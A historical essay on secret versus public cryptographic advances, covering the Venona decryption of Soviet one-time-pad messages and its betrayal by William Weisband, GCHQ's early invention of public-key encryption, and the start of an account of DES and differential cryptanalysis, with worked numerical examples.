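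The United States tested a two-stage hydrogen device, code-named Mike, on 1 November 1952. It exploded with the force of 10 million tons of TNT, about 740 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a single-stage hydrogen bomb in August 1953, with a force of about 400,000 tons, and its first two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955. The American lead lasted nine months if the single-stage bomb counts as a match, and three years and three weeks if it does not.

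The longer figure better measures sole possession, because the Soviet device of 1953 was about twenty-five times weaker than Mike and its design could not be scaled up in the same way. The shorter figure is closer to how the lead felt politically, since a bomb with a yield of 400,000 tons of TNT could already destroy most of a large city. Neither figure measures the lead in usable weapons, because Mike was an experimental installation far too large for any aircraft. The United States first tested two-stage devices compact enough to become bombs in the spring of 1954, and counting from then, the lead was about twenty months.

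The official stockpile figures also suggest that the United States had few hydrogen bombs for much of those three years. The combined power of all American nuclear weapons was 73 megatons (million tons of TNT) in 1953, 339 in 1954 and 2,880 in 1955, the year the Soviet Union caught up.

This second lead was worth even less in diplomacy than the first, because the Soviet Union already had atomic bombs when it began. In July 1955, four months before the Soviet two-stage test, President Eisenhower told Soviet leaders at a summit in Geneva that a country using such weapons "genuinely risked destroying itself". Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, recalled going home encouraged, having realised that "our enemies probably feared us as much as we feared them".

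## How Venona broke Soviet messages and was betrayed from inside, 1943 to 1980

Venona was an American project to read Soviet intelligence messages of the 1940s. It began at Arlington Hall, the US Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia, on 1 February 1943 and ended on 1 October 1980. A Soviet agent joined the section doing the work in early 1945, more than a year before his colleagues could read any part of a KGB message. (Historians use "KGB", the later name of the Soviet civilian intelligence service, for the 1940s too.) Work on the telegrams the Americans had already collected went on for another 35 years, since Moscow could not take them back. But Moscow could change the ciphers it was still using, and in 1948 the United States lost its best access to current Soviet communications.

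### The one-time pad

Soviet clerks encrypted each telegram in two steps. They replaced each word or phrase with a number from a codebook, then added random digits to those numbers from a booklet called a *one-time pad*. Only the sender and the receiver had copies of the pad, and they were supposed to use each page only once.

The clerks added digit by digit without carrying, so 8 + 6 gives 4 instead of 14. If the codebook number is 3814 and the pad number is 7645, the cipher text is 0459. Anyone who intercepts 0459 learns nothing about the codebook number, because every codebook number gives 0459 when added to some pad number. For example, 5029 gives it with the pad number 5430. A codebreaker who could try every Enigma key would eventually recognise the one that produced German. But trying every possible key against a one-time pad message produces every possible message of that length, and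 the codebreaker can't tell which one was sent.

The protection disappears if two messages use the same page:

```
                  Message A       Message B
code numbers      3814  2270      5029  6108
pad page          7645  1983      7645  1983
cipher text       0459  3153      2664  7081
```

Subtract B's cipher text from A's, again digit by digit and without borrowing, and the result is 8895 6172. Subtracting the original code numbers gives the same result. In symbols, if *m₁* and *m₂* are the coded messages and *k* is the key on the page, then

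(*m₁* + *k*) − (*m₂* + *k*) = *m₁* − *m₂*

The key has cancelled out. A codebreaker who correctly guesses that message B begins with 5029 can add it to 8895 to get 3814, the first number of message A. The codebreaker can also subtract the guess from B's cipher text to get 7645, the number on the pad.

Codebreakers can also defeat a one-time pad system by obtaining the pads or working out exactly how their makers generated the digits, according to Benson (1995), who wrote the NSA's internal history of Venona with the codebreaker Cecil Phillips. British codebreakers studied Soviet diplomatic telegrams before 1941 but gave up after concluding that the messages were encrypted with one-time pads. John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, later recalled having a room full of these telegrams thrown away, which he and his colleagues came to regret.

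### How the codebreakers found the reused pages

The Soviet centre that made the pads had printed some pages more than once, and clerks used the duplicates without realising it. Historians usually date the duplicate printing to 1942. That date fits Phillips's view that the first test worked because it used trade messages from 1942 and early 1943, and would have failed with messages sent a year later.

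The project's first two staff were Gene Grabeel, a schoolteacher until a few weeks earlier, and Lieutenant Leonard Zubko. They shared a room with a British liaison officer who was not supposed to know about their work, so they had to whisper. They worked from several filing cabinets of telegrams that the army had intercepted, photographed at cable companies or received from the wartime censors. Analysts eventually sorted the telegrams into five cipher systems, used by trade officials, diplomats, the KGB, army intelligence (the GRU) and naval intelligence. About three-quarters of the telegrams were trade messages, mostly about American supplies for the Soviet war effort.

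In October 1943 Lieutenant Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in civilian life, had punched-card machines compare the beginnings and ends of 10,000 trade messages. Two messages that open with the same words and use the same key page have identical cipher text at that point. Among the roughly 50 million possible pairs of messages, about 500 would agree by chance in one particular five-digit group, but probably none would agree in two groups in a row. Hallock's comparison found seven long matches. Frank Lewis and Karl Elmquist then discovered that many of the messages sent before and after the matching ones also shared pages. The participants disagreed about who deserved the credit, and Grabeel remembered Lewis finding the first matches.

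At the time, codebreakers believed they needed more than two messages enciphered with the same pad page to solve them, and Arlington Hall never found more than two. It made progress by guessing parts of the text, as Bletchley Park had done with Enigma. Genevieve Feinstein correctly suggested that each later part of a long trade message began with the number of the part before it, which made the first four code groups of those parts almost certain.

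In November 1944 Phillips, Feinstein and Lucille Campbell broke into the KGB's cipher, though they did not yet know whose it was. Some pages of the KGB's pads were duplicated in the trade pads, so a telegram about machine parts could help uncover the key to a spy's report.

Removing the key left only codebook numbers, and Arlington Hall had no copy of the book. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, worked out the meanings from context. The KGB book used in 1944 and 1945 listed its entries alphabetically, so each word he identified narrowed the choices for its neighbours. By April 1949 the team knew the meanings of 4,144 code numbers, about half of those it eventually recovered.

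The KGB had used an earlier, more difficult codebook until late 1943, and the Americans did not break into it until December 1953. They realised only then that they already had a copy of part of it, a photocopy of the partly burned book that an American intelligence team had found in a German castle in 1945. According to the NSA's booklet *The Venona Story*, the main breakthroughs did not depend on captured codebooks. Arlington Hall's codebreakers did get clues by reading the messages of Japanese military attachés, which described Japanese and Finnish work on Soviet ciphers.

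### What the messages revealed

The project produced about 3,000 translations, many of them with gaps. They cover a small part of what Soviet intelligence sent, because nobody could read a message unless its page had a duplicate that the Americans also held. The NSA's figures show how much this varied:

| Messages | Share that codebreakers could read |
|---|---|
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1942 | 1.8% |
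| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1943 | 15% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1944 | 49% |
| KGB, Washington to Moscow, 1945 | 1.5% |
| Naval intelligence, between Washington and Moscow, 1943 | about 50% |

The codebreakers also read messages only long after they were sent, except for some traffic between Moscow and Canberra. Gardner extracted his first phrase from a KGB message in July 1946, nearly two years after it was sent from New York. On 20 December 1946 he broke into a message of 2 December 1944 and found a list of the leading scientists working on the atomic bomb. In spring 1947, other messages showed that someone in the War Department had been giving the KGB highly classified information.

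The KGB referred to its agents by cover names, so a readable message did not by itself identify a spy. From October 1948 Robert Lamphere of the FBI checked details in Gardner's translations, such as journeys and family circumstances, against the bureau's files. In August 1949 he and his colleagues identified the source whose cover name was REST, later changed to CHARLES, as Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who had passed on the design of the plutonium bomb.

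Investigators took longer to identify Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a group of agents in New York. Gardner had found his cover names, ANTENNA and LIBERAL, in 1947, and one message named LIBERAL's wife as Ethel. At the end of 1949 the investigators still considered another engineer, Joel Barr, a possible match. Lamphere reported in late June 1950 that ANTENNA was probably Rosenberg.

By August 1958, according to Benson, analysts had identified only 222 of the 653 cover names in the messages between Moscow and the United States. Benson also warns that a name in the messages does not prove that the person knowingly worked for Soviet intelligence, since some of the names belonged to public figures whose loyalty nobody doubted.

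### A Soviet agent in the Russian section

William Weisband had worked for Soviet intelligence since 1934. In 1941 and 1942 he collected aircraft secrets in Los Angeles from Jones Orin York, who worked for the aircraft maker Northrop. At their first meeting he identified himself with the matching half of York's torn photograph of the child star Shirley Temple. Weisband then joined the American army, which needed linguists. He served in codebreaking units in the Mediterranean and came to Arlington Hall in October 1944. He arrived without the usual security check, but Colonel Harold Hayes, who had known him overseas, vouched for him.

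By early 1945 Weisband was in the Russian section, and that February the KGB arranged to meet him again. He spoke fluent Russian and his job was to help anyone with a language problem, so he had a reason to look at almost everything. He asked the section's secretary to show him anything interesting that she typed. After briefings for senior officials, he pressed the speaker to explain how the codebreakers had solved messages enciphered with the same page of key. Gardner remembered working on the list of atomic scientists while Weisband looked over his shoulder.

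Yuri Modin, a KGB officer, later confirmed that Weisband told Moscow about this work, according to *The Greatest Intelligence Disaster in U.S. History*, a 2003 paper by NSA officers Benson and John Schindler. Moscow may therefore have known of Venona almost as soon as it produced results. Elizabeth Bentley, a courier who left the KGB and went to the FBI in 1945, said that the KGB had already learned a little about the American effort in 1944.

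### The loss of current Soviet systems in 1948

Venona used old messages, but Arlington Hall and its British partners were also attacking the ciphers the Soviet government was still using. This work, code-named Bourbon, had made great progress by 1948 against high-level military and civil systems. Benson and Schindler call it a "second ULTRA". Then the five most valuable systems all became unreadable or went off the air.

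Benson and Schindler argue that the Americans lost access to Soviet messages gradually, over several months starting in mid-1948, rather than on a single "Black Friday", 29 October, as popular accounts claim. The evidence for their version is stronger. In July, Weisband asked his KGB contact to have Moscow change its ciphers more slowly, because he was afraid of being caught. In August, the Soviets ordered their armed forces to send enciphered messages as much as possible by landline, which the Americans could not intercept by radio. The US Navy had finished a study of these changes by 26 October, three days before the supposed Black Friday.

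The "Black Friday" legend also has more than one date. Benson's earlier history discusses a version set on 20 December 1949, when the Soviet diplomatic service is supposed to have changed its ciphers. He points out that the day was not a Friday and made no real difference to Venona. Still, a gradual loss could have included one especially bad day. In November 1948 the head of GCHQ wrote to Hayes, by then chief of the Army Security Agency, about what Benson describes as the sudden disappearance of high-grade traffic.

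Establishing that Weisband was responsible took longer. The Navy found no clear sign of a leak in its study and thought the Soviet changes could be ordinary security improvements. Frank Rowlett, who directed much of the codebreaking, remembered that the official inquiries had concluded the Soviets discovered their own weaknesses, though he suspected a spy. As late as 1995 Benson wrote that nobody could attribute the changes to Weisband with certainty.

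Better evidence then came from a 1948 memo in the KGB's archives. It states that Weisband had supplied many documents for a year, and that Moscow had used them to take defensive measures, "resulting in the reduced efficiency of the American deciphering service". The memo is consistent with the timing of the losses and with Weisband's own fear that Moscow was moving too fast. Although intelligence officers have reason to exaggerate their successes, this leaves little doubt that he did much of the damage. Soviet security officers could have found some of the weaknesses themselves, so the memo does not show that every system was lost because of him.

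The United States had few other sources inside the Soviet Union, and codebreaking gave Washington no warning before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Dissatisfaction with American intelligence led to the Brownell Committee's inquiry and to the creation of the NSA in November 1952.

### Philby and the escape of Maclean

Kim Philby, a Soviet spy in MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, came to Washington as its representative in October 1949. He was briefed on Venona and regularly received summaries of its translations, so he did not need to visit Arlington Hall often. He met Gardner only a few times and said little. The story that he watched Gardner at work is wrong, and probably arose from confusion with Weisband.

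He arrived too late to save Fuchs, but he could follow the search for another agent. Telegrams from the KGB in Washington in 1945 quoted secret messages of the British Foreign Office and labelled them "Material G". Gardner first thought that G might be a type of document. Other telegrams mentioned someone called GOMER or GOMMER, the Russian spelling of HOMER, but nobody could connect these names with certainty. In August 1950 Carolyn Gray, an American codebreaker, recovered a passage in which G had deciphered a telegram from Churchill to Roosevelt, so G had to be a person. Codebreakers broke another HOMER message in early 1951, and the search closed in on Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who had served in Washington.

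Philby warned Maclean, who fled in late May 1951 with Guy Burgess, another British official working for Moscow. The authorities recalled Philby to London soon afterwards. His cover name, STANLEY, appeared in telegrams between Moscow and London from September 1945. The codebreakers seem to have first recovered it in September 1951, three months after he had left for London.

### Why Venona survived its betrayal

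Ultra depended on reading each day's new messages, so the German navy could have shut Bletchley Park out by redesigning Enigma. Venona relied on a fixed stock of telegrams and a mistake the Soviet Union had already made, so new pads could protect future messages but not the thousands already in American files. Moscow could only warn or withdraw its agents before the codebreakers identified them, as it did with Maclean and Burgess.

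In the 1960s the Americans and British also obtained Soviet telegrams that Sweden had collected between 1940 and 1945, some from a tap on an international cable. These filled gaps in the American files and gave the codebreakers more chances to find duplicate pages.

The messages still lost value with age. Almost none of the readable ones were sent after 1945, and new breaks tended to lead to even older messages. Lamphere left the FBI in 1955, and the bureau's regular visits to the codebreakers stopped, although the CIA remained interested. The NSA carried on because the agencies it served still hoped to identify more cover names. In 1978 it decided to stop within two years, since the best material was exhausted and such old cases had become very difficult to investigate. The staff still issued 39 first-time translations during the final phase.

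### What secrecy cost

Venona helped expose Weisband, who had betrayed it. In 1949 the FBI found one of York's KGB contacts, Amadeo Sabatini, in the translations and questioned him. Sabatini led the bureau to York, who named Weisband in April 1950. The agency Weisband then worked for suspended him in May. He denied everything, failed to return to a grand jury when ordered, and served a year in prison for contempt of court.

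The government never charged Weisband with espionage. A trial would have revealed that the United States was reading Soviet ciphers, and his former employers were content to see him go to prison quietly. The same concern limited the investigation. The FBI never interviewed Gardner, Phillips or Grabeel, all of whom had seen how Weisband behaved. In 1960 the NSA's director of security still did not know what York had told the FBI ten years earlier. In 1966 officials discussed approaching Weisband but apparently never did, and he died the following year. According to Benson and Schindler, a KGB officer came to his home with a bag of cash a week after his death.

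Weisband probably appears in the Venona messages as ZVENO ("link"). In June 1943 the KGB in New York reported that this agent had just taken an Italian course in a place whose name ended in "-INGTON, VIRGINIA" and would soon leave for Britain. His contact was to greet him as Bill. The codebreakers did not produce their best translation of the message until 1979, and nobody connected it with Weisband until the 1990s. Benson called the match possible in 1995, and he and Schindler treated it as settled in 2003 after finding further connections to Weisband in two other messages.

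Secrecy also kept Venona from people who could have used it. The CIA did not get regular access until 1952, almost three years after Philby did. Bentley named dozens of people as Soviet sources, but she had no documents and many Americans did not believe her. The NSA says the messages confirm most of what she told the FBI, yet nobody could cite them in public.

The NSA released the first 49 translations, about atomic espionage, in July 1995, nearly 49 years after Gardner read the list of scientists and 15 years after the project closed. The secret had originally been kept from the Soviet Union, which had known about Venona since the 1940s and had dissolved by the time of the release.

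## Public-key cryptography, invented in secret at GCHQ and again in public

Enigma operators and Soviet clerks could not send a secret message until someone had delivered the same key to both ends. Between 1969 and 1974, three GCHQ employees worked out how to avoid this delivery. James Ellis argued that two people who share no secret can still communicate secretly, and Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods for doing so. American university researchers then made the same discoveries independently. GCHQ had the idea about six years before they did but made almost no use of its lead.

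### The cost of delivering keys

In the 1960s, someone had to carry keys to every cipher machine in the British forces, lock them up and destroy them after use. Cocks recalls in G-Research's *Cliff Cocks on the origins of public key cryptography* (2024) that the cost kept rising because the forces were issuing cipher equipment to lower and lower levels of command. The number of keys can grow much faster than the number of users. If every pair of users in a network of 1,000 needs its own key, the network needs 499,500 keys.

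According to Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999), the military asked Ellis to look into the problem at the start of 1969. He worked for the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), the part of GCHQ that protected British communications. Like everyone else, he assumed that the sender and receiver needed to share a secret.

Ellis changed his mind when he came across a Bell Telephone Laboratories report from October 1944. It described a telephone system in which the receiver plays random noise onto the line while the sender speaks. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, but the receiver knows what noise it added and can subtract it. The sender needs no secret. The system was impractical, but it convinced him that strangers could communicate secretly if the receiver took part in the encryption.

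### Ellis's proof that it was possible

Ellis wondered in bed one night whether the same thing could work with ordinary written messages, and found a proof within minutes. *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (Ellis, 1970) presents the proof using three enormous tables, here called A, B and C. Everyone, including the eavesdropper, may have copies.

1. The receiver picks a random number *k*, looks it up in table A, which lists numbers in a jumbled order, and sends the result, *x*, to the sender.
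2. The sender finds column *x* of table B, looks up the message there and sends back the entry, *z*. Every column is jumbled differently.
3. Table C gives the original message for each pair of *k* and *z*. The receiver knows both and reads it off.

The eavesdropper knows *x* and *z* but not *k*, so must search column *x* of table B for the entry *z*. For a message of 100 bits, or about twenty letters, the column has 2¹⁰⁰ entries. At a billion entries a second, the search could take 40 trillion years. Using equally large numbers makes searching table A for *k* just as slow.

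Nobody could build such tables either, since table B would need 2²⁰⁰ entries. Ellis acknowledged that his argument might therefore look specious. He claimed only that such a system was possible in theory, and hoped that someone would find a formula to replace the tables. He called the idea *non-secret encryption*. Cocks's slides, *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (2008), record that GCHQ's chief mathematician had no objection in principle but could not think how to implement it. Several studies over the next three years produced nothing useful.

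### Cocks's scheme and RSA

Cocks joined GCHQ in September 1973 after studying number theory at university. About six weeks later his mentor, Nick Patterson, told him about Ellis's idea. Cocks did not know how many people had already failed to make it work, and he solved the problem in half an hour.

His solution relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product seems to be very hard. In the steps below, *a* mod *n* means the remainder after dividing *a* by *n*. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, gives the whole method in about a page:

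1. The receiver picks two primes, *p* and *q*, such that *p* does not divide *q* − 1 and *q* does not divide *p* − 1. The receiver keeps them secret and publishes their product, *n* = *pq*.
2. The sender writes the message as a number *m* smaller than *n*, and sends *c* = *m*ⁿ mod *n*.
3. The receiver finds a number *p*′ such that *pp*′ mod (*q* − 1) = 1, and a number *q*′ such that *qq*′ mod (*p* − 1) = 1.
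4. The receiver computes *c*^(*p*′) mod *q* and *c*^(*q*′) mod *p*. These are the remainders of *m* after division by *q* and by *p*, and only one number below *n* has both.

With *p* = 5, *q* = 7 and the message *m* = 3, the calculation is:

```
published     n = 5 × 7 = 35
sender        3^35 mod 35 = 12
receiver      p' = 5, because 5 × 5 = 25 and 25 mod 6 = 1
              q' = 3, because 7 × 3 = 21 and 21 mod 4 = 1
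              12^5 mod 7 = 3
              12^3 mod 5 = 3
```

Only 3 is below 35 and leaves a remainder of 3 in both cases, so the receiver knows the message is 3. An eavesdropper has seen only 35 and 12.

The method works because of a theorem Pierre de Fermat stated in the seventeenth century. It implies that adding a multiple of *q* − 1 to a positive exponent does not change the remainder when the power is divided by a prime *q*. The sender's exponent *pq* equals *p* + *p*(*q* − 1), so it has the same effect as *p* alone. Raising the result to the power *p*′ then undoes the encryption, because *pp*′ is 1 plus a multiple of *q* − 1. The same reasoning works for division by *p*.

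An eavesdropper would have to factor *n* to find *p*′ and *q*′. Cocks estimated that this would take about *n* to the power of one quarter steps, which is about 2²⁵⁰ steps when *n* is 1,000 bits long. The work of encrypting and decrypting grows only as a small power of the number of digits in *n*.

In April 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT published a more general version, now called RSA after their initials. The receiver chooses a public exponent *e* and finds a private exponent *d* such that *de* mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 1. The sender encrypts the message *m* as *c* = *mᵉ* mod *n*, and the receiver recovers it as *m* = *cᵈ* mod *n*. Cocks's scheme is the case in which *e* = *n*. With the same primes and *e* = 5, the message 3 becomes 3⁵ mod 35 = 33. Here *d* also happens to be 5, so the receiver computes 33⁵ mod 35 and gets 3.

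Ellis considered the differences superficial, but he noted that a free choice of *e* makes encryption simpler. Raising a number to a 1,000-bit power takes about 1,000 squarings and up to 1,000 further multiplications. With *e* = 3, the sender needs only one squaring and one multiplication.

The MIT researchers also used the method for digital signatures. The owner of *d* applies it to a message, and anyone can use the public *e* to check that the message came from the owner. Cocks's mathematics would have allowed this too, but he did not suggest it in his note.

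### Williamson's key exchange

Early in 1974 Cocks described his scheme to Williamson, a friend from school who had just joined GCHQ. Williamson did not believe such a thing was possible. He spent five hours looking for a mistake and came up with another method instead.

Williamson (1974), in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, describes a method that works like passing a box back and forth with two padlocks. The sender locks the message by raising it to a secret power, and the receiver adds a second lock by raising the result to another secret power and returns it. The sender then removes the first lock and sends the message back, and the receiver removes the second. Each message takes three transmissions, compared with two in Cocks's scheme.

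Williamson later found a simpler way for two people to agree on a key, which they can use with an ordinary cipher. Suppose they publicly choose the modulus 17 and the base 3. One picks the secret number 5 and sends 3⁵ mod 17 = 5. The other picks 7 and sends 3⁷ mod 17 = 11. Each raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number. The first gets 11⁵ mod 17 = 10, and the second gets 5⁷ mod 17 = 10. Both now have the key 10, which neither of them sent. With large enough numbers, an eavesdropper has no known quick way to work out the secret numbers.

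Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the same exchange in November 1976. The only difference Ellis mentions is that they required the modulus to be prime.

Later accounts often confuse who did what. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits Ellis with the factoring system of 1973, although Cocks wrote the note that introduced it. Ellis complained that people often credited him with the key exchange, which he insisted was Williamson's. Singh writes that Williamson discovered the exchange during his five-hour search in early 1974, but Williamson's paper from that January contains only the three-step method, and Cocks dates the exchange to that autumn.

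### How long GCHQ was ahead

| Idea | GCHQ | Public researchers | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret, in theory | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption based on factoring | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4½ months |
| Key exchange, by date of discovery | Williamson, autumn 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, by November 1976 | about 2 years |
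| Key exchange, by date of paper | Williamson, 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | about 3 months |

GCHQ's lead in theory is the least certain. Cocks dates Diffie and Hellman's paper on the concept to January 1976, five months before they presented it at a conference. That earlier date would cut the lead to six years. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had a related idea as early as the autumn of 1974. In the version he later published, one person sends the other a million puzzles, each containing a different key. The other person solves one at random and says which one it was, without revealing the key. An eavesdropper has to solve half a million puzzles on average to find that key.

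GCHQ's monopoly began with Cocks's note, which described the agency's first working scheme. Merkle's puzzles are a poor match for it, because an eavesdropper's work is only about the square of the honest users' work. Diffie and Hellman's exchange is a closer match, since it lets strangers set up a secret key with a practical amount of computation. The monopoly therefore lasted three years if any practical method counts as a match, and almost three and a half if only RSA does.

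### Whether the public inventors had help

There is no good evidence that the Americans had a hint from an insider. Hellman recalls in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002) that colleagues told him he was crazy to compete with the NSA, which had spent heavily on cryptography for decades. Singh describes the academics' discovery as wholly independent. The order of discovery supports him, since the academics published the key exchange before the factoring method, whereas GCHQ found the factoring method first.

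Diffie seems to have heard about the earlier work only in the early 1980s. According to Campbell, in *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, a speech by Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, alerted Diffie to it. Inman claimed that the agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. In September 1982 Diffie went to Cheltenham, where GCHQ has its headquarters, to ask Ellis about it.

The two surviving accounts of Diffie's conversation with Ellis differ. In Singh's version, Diffie asked how Ellis had invented public-key cryptography, and Ellis replied after a long pause that Diffie's side "did much more with it than we did". Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* summarises Ellis's classified memo, in which he answers, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" Ellis had reason to sound discreet in a memo for his employers, so Singh's version could be closer to the truth. The meeting took place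 five years after the public researchers had published everything important.

### Why GCHQ made little use of it

GCHQ studied how to build the system and decided it would cost too much. Cocks said in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that this was correct at the time, because the system would have needed special hardware and still have been very slow. Its purpose was to save money on keys, so an expensive system would have defeated that purpose.

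Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to complete one key exchange, producing 1,600 bits of key. But he thought that special equipment could easily reach the speed of a telegraph and that GCHQ could build the system with the technology it had, so cost was a bigger obstacle than the state of computing.

Williamson was more worried about security. He had no proof that his method was hard to break, and wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption". He admitted that ordinary ciphers had no such proof either. He also wrote that someone who knew more number theory would have to choose suitable values, and that he lacked the background to follow new research on the complexity of calculations. Campbell points out that a university researcher in his position could have asked the best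 mathematicians in the world.

Another problem was *authentication*, or checking who sent a message. Anyone can encrypt a message to the receiver, including an impostor. An impostor on the line can also give each side a false public key and read everything that passes between them. Cocks records that this worried CESG and that Ellis learned a solution from Diffie and Hellman's first paper, so the public researchers were ahead of GCHQ on this point.

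GCHQ also had little need for the invention. Its military and diplomatic customers already had couriers to deliver keys and safes to store them. People without these arrangements, such as a shop and its buyers, had more to gain, but GCHQ did not work for them. Few people outside government had a professional interest in cryptography in the 1970s.

GCHQ's managers at first agreed not to seek a patent, because doing so would have revealed the method and they doubted that anyone could patent mathematics. When Diffie and Hellman applied for one, Williamson wanted to block them by publishing GCHQ's work, but his superiors refused. By the early 1980s they were starting to regret it.

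Campbell concludes that Ellis and his colleagues never understood the significance of their discovery. This judgment seems too harsh about encryption, since Ellis wrote in 1970 that the potential advantages were "too obvious to need specification", but it is fairer about signatures and commerce. The cost of computing explains why GCHQ could not benefit from its lead while it lasted. Cocks dates the first experimental hardware to about 1980 and the first products, including the American STU-III secure telephone, to about 1985, long after the lead had ended.

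### What the NSA knew and did

In July 1976, Ellis saw Diffie and Hellman's first paper and judged that they had little idea how to put their concept into practice. According to Bomgardner, they succeeded a month later. Like the American forecasters of the Soviet bomb, Ellis underestimated how quickly others would catch up. GCHQ had shared its discovery with its allies, and in an internal memorandum of 15 October 1976, Andrew Arenth of the NSA reported that Diffie and Hellman had found the method based on logarithms. He concluded that non-secret encryption was no longer a secret.

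Boak's *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (1981), a set of secret lectures for newcomers to the NSA, gives the fullest account of the agency's reasoning. Boak says the NSA and GCHQ had both studied public-key cryptography since a British colleague proposed it. The NSA was not sure that factoring was really hard, because few good mathematicians had ever had a strong reason to try it.

Boak also lists practical drawbacks. Users would still have to guard their secret primes and replace them regularly, so some of the old work of managing keys would remain. The key would have to be about 1,000 bits long even for a short message, and one wrong bit would make the whole message unreadable. The NSA was therefore not ready to accept public-key cryptography as "a wave of the future". Boak thought it might be useful for sending keys for ordinary ciphers to small groups. Sending or agreeing on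 such keys later became one of its main uses on the internet.

The agency still classified its own work on the subject as secret in 1981, four years after the MIT publication, but it had less control over other people's work. NSA officials feared that open research would teach foreign governments to protect their messages better. Corrigan-Gibbs's *Keeping Secrets* describes the resulting conflict with the Stanford researchers. Boak mentions "half-hearted attempts" to compare cryptography with nuclear weapons research, which American law restricted. He doubted that legal or financial pressure would work, and expected more from the goodwill of universities.

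Secrecy also kept the discovery from people on the same side. Campbell reports that a leading American designer of systems for verifying arms control treaties first read about digital signatures in *Scientific American*. The designer started work immediately, and by 1986 equipment using RSA was in place around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Cocks also learned about RSA from the magazine.

### The disclosure of 1997 and doubts about the claim

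In 1984, GCHQ considered announcing the work to win the confidence of customers outside the armed forces and the diplomatic service. Richard Walton, a colleague of Ellis, told Singh that the plan collapsed in the uproar over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the retired intelligence officer Peter Wright. Ellis wrote his history in 1987, after he retired. *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (1997), a mailing-list message, quotes CESG's introduction, which says that the agency decided "on balance to keep the record internal".

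The immediate reason for the release in December 1997 was that Cocks was going to present new research at a conference in Cirencester and expected questions about his part in the early work. Academics had been asking him about the rumours for years. Campbell dates the release to 16 December, and the cryptographer Matt Blaze told a mailing list about it that day in *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997). Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) gives 1 December, which is probably too early. Ellis had died on 25 November, before either date.

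Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery independently, but Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, was dissatisfied with the evidence. CESG had put retyped papers on its website and would not provide copies of the originals, so historians could not check whether anyone had changed the wording or the dates.

Later releases have answered most of this objection. The National Security Archive now provides a scan of Ellis's 1970 report, with its SECRET markings. The best evidence comes from the NSA, whose staff had no reason to invent a British discovery in documents they expected to stay secret. Arenth described Williamson's 1974 paper in an October 1976 memorandum, and Boak told his students in 1981 about the British colleague who had the idea first. Boak's lectures also count against Inman's claim of a separate American discovery, since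 Boak credited the British and mentioned no earlier work at the NSA.

The evidence that GCHQ came first is weakest for Williamson's key exchange. His paper on it is dated two months after Diffie and Hellman presented their concept in June 1976, so the claim that he found it earlier depends on what he and his colleagues remembered. But he is unlikely to have taken the method from their conference paper, because Diffie and Hellman did not yet have a practical method.

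## How far secret cryptanalysis stayed ahead of open research after 1974

By 1974 the designers of a new American cipher knew a powerful method of attack that open researchers did not publish until 1990. That lead of about 16 years was far longer than GCHQ's lead of about three years in finding a working public-key method. In later cases where outsiders could compare secret work with public work, they found a smaller gap or none. The longest advantage of the period came from rigged cipher machines, which the CIA sold through a Swiss company for almost fifty years.

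### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and central computer. Otherwise, a thief who tapped the line could record a message authorising a payment and resend it repeatedly. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, wanted a cipher that any American business or civilian agency could use, and it asked the NSA for help. The NSA did not offer its own design. Landau (2000) writes in *Standing the Test of Time* that the agency feared that anyone who cracked one might learn how to attack its other systems. IBM's entry became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

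DES encrypts 64 bits of a message at a time with a 56-bit key. It splits the block into two halves and puts them through 16 rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Expand the right half to 48 bits by repeating some of them, and combine these with 48 bits of the key. The combining operation, XOR (written ⊕), gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match.
2. Feed the result into eight fixed tables, called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four.
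3. Shuffle the 32 bits that come out, XOR them with the left half, and swap the halves.

The security of DES depends on the tables, because an attacker could undo everything else with simple algebra.

### How differential cryptanalysis works

Differential cryptanalysis uses pairs of messages that differ in a way the attacker has chosen. The cipher combines both messages with the same key bits, so those bits cancel out when the two results are compared, as the reused pad pages did in Venona. The attacker therefore knows the difference between the two inputs to a table without knowing the inputs themselves. A table with four output bits has 16 possible output differences, which ideally would be equally common. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) counted how often each one occurs. When the inputs to the first table differ by 110100, only eight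 output differences are possible, and 0010 occurs a quarter of the time.

The same counts reveal key bits. Suppose the attacker knows the message bits that meet the key at the first table, and sees an output difference of 0100:

```
message bits                    000001 and 110101  (difference 110100)
output difference               0100
only inputs that produce it     010011 and 100111
possible key bits               000001 ⊕ 010011 = 010010
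                                000001 ⊕ 100111 = 100110
```

Only two of the 64 possible values for these six key bits survive, and another pair of messages will usually decide between them.

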